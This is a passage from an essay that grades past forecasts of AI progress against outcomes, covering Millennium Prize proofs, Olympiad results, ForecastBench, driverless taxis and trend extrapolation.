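| Simon, 1965 | When will machines be able to do any work a man can do? | Yes | 1985 | Missed; people still do most housework |

These forecasts can't give a success rate, since there are only 13 and most are interesting because of what happened later. For example, no forecast in the table for an undemonstrated task has proved too optimistic, but others have. In 1955 John von Neumann expected people to be intervening in the weather and climate on a large scale within a few decades.

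The questions are also only loosely comparable. LEAP counts an AI that helps a mathematician, while Grace and colleagues ruled out further human input. Metaculus requires a journal to publish the result. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof could therefore count as a success on one question and not on another.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

OpenAI released its proof less than a year after the LEAP survey closed. The median expert in that survey had given a 20% chance of such a result by 2030. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Williams reports that on the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's.

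The LEAP question is still unresolved because it counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the panel's main paper, explains this rule in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The institute waits at least two years after a suitable outlet publishes a solution, and mathematicians must also have generally accepted it. If a journal publishes OpenAI's proof in early 2027, the institute could recognise it in early 2029. But the institute took about seven years to recognise the only earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture. A similar delay would push the decision to 2034, and the answer for 2030 would be "no" even though AI had solved the problem in 2026.

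Forecasters who knew the rule had to multiply two probabilities. Someone who saw a 40% chance of a proof in time, and a 50% chance that the institute would recognise it by 2030, should have answered 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Forecasters may therefore have been more confident in AI than the median suggests. Mayland himself gave 2% by 2027, because a qualifying proof would have had to be published by the end of 2025. He gave 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040.

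A quarter of the experts gave a probability of at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts pointed to AI's gold-medal performance at the Olympiad and to how easily mathematicians can check a proof. They also often cited a remark by Demis Hassabis in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes, which another company solved about two months later than Hassabis had suggested.

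Experts with low forecasts answered that Olympiad contestants solve their problems in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a career. Many thought a solution would require deep new concepts that language models could not produce. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was still very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

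Some relied on past success rates. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prizes began. At that rate, the chance of another solution within five years is

1 − e^(−5/25) ≈ 18%

Mayland thought it fairer to count from when mathematicians first posed the problems, about 100 years ago on average by his estimate. That gives one solution in 700 problem-years. The six remaining problems add 30 problem-years over the next five years, so the chance of another solution in that time falls to about 30/700, or 4%. Both figures are reasonable estimates of how often human mathematicians succeed, but they don't help much in predicting what 10,000 AI agents will do. Mayland gave more weight to Hassabis's remark.

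One expert wrote that training a model to surpass experts, with no human example to follow, might be a different kind of problem from training it to match them, because developers need problems for which they can reward the right answer. Formal proof largely removes this difficulty, since Lean can verify a proof that no human has found. The argument is stronger for tasks such as long-term policy advice, where nobody has a comparable check.

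The answer options offered may affect a forecast. Two of Mantic's prediction markets shared the title *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* and had almost identical wording. In July 2025, traders on one gave a 31% chance to the years 2025–2029, while traders on the other gave 55%. The first market divided the period up to 2050 into five options and the second divided it into two, which may have led people to spread their bets differently. Few people traded on either, so some of the gap could be chance.

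### Why the stricter question may stay open

The Metaculus forecasters gave a 26.5% chance that an AI working independently would meet their question's conditions before 2030, and a 25% chance that none would do so before August 2045. OpenAI's proof came about three months after these forecasts were recorded. Whoever resolves the question will have to decide whether OpenAI's agents worked independently, because staff directed some of their work. Alpöge guided Claude on the Riemann proof more closely than OpenAI's staff guided their agents.

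The publication requirement may also cause a delay. OpenAI wrote a paper that referees can read, but Alpöge released no proof that a person can follow, as Romero (2026) points out in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. A journal could accept the shorter Lean version based on the computer checks, but its referees would have to give up their usual practice of reading the argument.

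The median of December 2035 could therefore be far too late if a journal publishes OpenAI's proof and Metaculus accepts that the agents worked alone. If Metaculus doesn't accept this, another AI will have to solve a problem with less help, and the median may turn out to be reasonable.

### Exams that people had already passed

Dozens of teenagers win gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad every year, so everyone in the 2022 tournament knew that the task was possible. They still gave AI very little chance of doing it by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a similar pattern for three standard tests of language models. These are the probabilities that forecasters had given to what then happened:

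| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave Olympiad gold an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%, both lower than the probability LEAP's median expert gave to a Millennium problem by 2030. The LEAP experts answered three years later, after AI had improved a great deal, and their forecasts covered a longer period, so the comparison doesn't show that existence proofs make forecasters more pessimistic.

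After every model failed on the hardest problem of the 2025 Olympiad, *hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicted that AI would solve the hardest one in 2026. Several systems did so that July, earning perfect scores.

In the same tournament, forecasters were too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The median superforecaster predicted that these machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Plants have always taken carbon dioxide from the air, and engineers already had machines that could do it. The forecasters misjudged how quickly companies would build more of them, which they couldn't have learned from a working example.

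### House wiring and driverless taxis

The 2023 survey allows a fairer comparison because researchers answered questions about demonstrated and undemonstrated tasks at the same time and in the same format. They put a 50% chance on AI being able to wire a new house, which electricians do every day, within 17 years. They gave it the same chance of being able to solve a long-standing unsolved mathematical problem within 27 years. AI solved such a problem less than three years after the survey, before it could wire a house.

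The researchers' date for the mathematical task, 2050, is 24 years later than the agents' result. OpenAI's staff gave the agents some direction, so a strict reader could say the task isn't quite complete, but that explains very little of the gap. The wiring forecast may still turn out to be right.

The researchers also expected AI to routinely produce theorems for top journals in 22 years, and to solve a famous problem five years after that. This order may also turn out to be reversed. According to *hurtling through 2026*, AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions within a couple of months in 2026, but several people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough to write the papers alone.

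The question format affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked half of the researchers by what year an event would reach a given probability, and the other half how probable it was by a given year. For AI that outperforms people at every task, the first format gave 17 years and the second 34. Unrepresentative respondents are a less likely explanation for the errors. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues), the journal version of the survey, reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates.

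Driving shows why AI can take longer than people expect to master a task that humans can already do. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, and driverless cars already carry paying passengers in some American cities. LEAP asked about the share of ride-hailing trips taken in driverless cars. That share also depends on regulation, manufacturing and the companies' funding. Mayland compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly.

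He started from the 0.27% share in late 2024 and assumed that it would double every year:

0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2% in 2027, and 0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3% in 2030

The median expert's forecast for 2030 was fairly close to his, but the median forecast for 2027 was 7.3%, which would require the share to triple every year. Even if it has tripled each year so far, people still drive about 97% of these trips. One expert on the panel remarked that progress in autonomous driving had always fallen short of Musk's predictions.

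Public figures have been too optimistic about AI doing other work that people do. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September. Only one, that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, came true. The other four were that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, write 90% of code by 2025, become smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025. The site looks for the most prominent predictions, and bold claims attract more attention than cautious ones, so its 20% success rate doesn't apply to forecasts in general.

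### Matching superforecasters

On ForecastBench, superforecasters led the best AI by 0.017 on the Brier score in October 2025. AI had improved by 0.015 over the previous year. At that rate it would close the gap in

0.017 / 0.015 ≈ 1.1 years

Bastani and colleagues fitted a trend line to estimate when AI would match superforecasters overall, which gave November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Separate trend lines gave June 2026 for questions based on statistics and August for market questions. These three dates conflict, because an AI that matched the superforecasters on both types by August would also match them overall by then. But all three were close. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI matched the superforecasters on statistical questions in May and on market questions by July.

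Cowen's forecast of one to two years now looks much better than Silver's 10 to 15, especially since Metaculus's professional forecasters and the best bots also tied in 2026. If Silver meant a superforecasting team that meets regularly and updates its forecasts, the contests haven't fully tested his prediction. It would still be surprising if AI took another decade to catch up with such a team.

LEAP's members were more cautious than the trend line even in February 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. One superforecaster thought the last part of the improvement would be "brutally hard". Another warned that, with several systems entering every two weeks, one would eventually pass the human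 score by luck. AI has so far only tied the human score, so the 2028 forecast could still be right if "beat" means a clear win.

### Persuasion without a date

Altman predicted an order of events but gave no year, so nobody can score his forecast as they would a probability. The first part has come true in a limited sense. AI has been more persuasive than human experts in text conversations, but no machine can talk almost anyone into almost anything.

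His expectation that persuasion would come early is harder to judge. The persuasion results appeared in June 2026, only three months before the Navier–Stokes proof, so AI surpassed human experts at persuasion and at some kinds of mathematics around the same time. It still fell short of researchers at inventing a training method. Whether persuasion came "well before" general intelligence will depend on when general intelligence arrives and how people define it.

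### Current abilities, brains and trends

Many forecasters start from what machines can do now. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Frey and Michael Osborne worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by whether the technology of the time could automate them, given enough data. They then trained an algorithm to extend these labels to 702 occupations, using ratings of how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each one required. They concluded that 47% of American workers were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They estimated the probability at 89% for taxi drivers and about 5% for mathematicians.

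Thirteen years after Frey and Osborne published their estimates, AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, and people still drive most taxis. Frey and Osborne were estimating whether computers could take over whole occupations, and mathematicians still have jobs, so the proof doesn't refute their figure for mathematicians. But their estimates would have badly misled anyone who used them to predict which tasks AI would do first.

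Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, offered a simpler rule in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2016: if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. The rule was a good guide to the next few years of progress in recognising speech and images. It did not cover problems that take people hours, such as those on which AI won Olympiad gold within nine years.

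Ng used a table of inputs and outputs to illustrate what AI could do, but some of its examples didn't fit his rule. Besides finding faces in photographs, the table included predicting whether a user would click on an advertisement and whether an aircraft engine was about to fail. Nobody can reliably make either prediction in a second by looking at the raw data. Machines could learn to make them because companies had millions of records of past clicks and long logs from engines. In these cases, the availability of data was a better sign of whether AI could succeed than human ability was.

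Forecasts based on current ability do better over short periods. Levy won his 1968 bet when computers were weak. By 1996 they were improving quickly, yet he said he would stake his life on Kasparov. De Neufville made a similar mistake more recently. He doubted that language models were the right tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at producing new insights, but he says their solutions to open mathematical problems changed his mind.

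Reasoning from what the brain can do avoids treating a present weakness as permanent. A forecaster who used Erdil's limits in 2022 would probably have put the chance of Olympiad gold above 2.3%, because AI companies were about to pass Erdil's estimate of the computing power needed for training. But the same reasoning applies to driving and housework, where Simon's and Musk's forecasts were far too early. It also provides no estimate for a proof that no one has found.

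Among dated forecasts, those that extend measured trends have the best record. Astral Codex Ten notes that people who extend lines on graphs had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that continued each existing trend, and even the group's median forecast didn't clearly beat it. This is partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

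A trend can also continue past human ability. In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from the improvement in chess programs to predict that they would beat the best human by 2000. Deep Blue did so in 1997. The forecast didn't need a human example, because the programs' ratings had been rising steadily and nothing about the world champion's level would stop that rise.

But forecasters have to choose which trend to extend, and the trend over Metaculus's first four seasons would have been a poor choice. Progress can also speed up suddenly. In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), an Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before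 the survey closed.

Forecasters have no trend to extrapolate for many tasks that have not yet been demonstrated. AI had solved none of the Millennium problems before 2026, so extrapolating from its record would only have predicted no solutions. Forecasters had to use substitutes such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers, and guess how much harder an open problem would be.

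Weather forecasting has a long record of improvement, but extrapolating from it could predict something impossible. Meteorologists have extended the useful range of forecasts by roughly a day per decade since about 1980. At that rate, forecasts that are now useful for 10 days would be useful for 30 in about two centuries. That would exceed the limit of about 17 days that simulations suggest for the middle latitudes, and past improvements don't show whether that limit is real.
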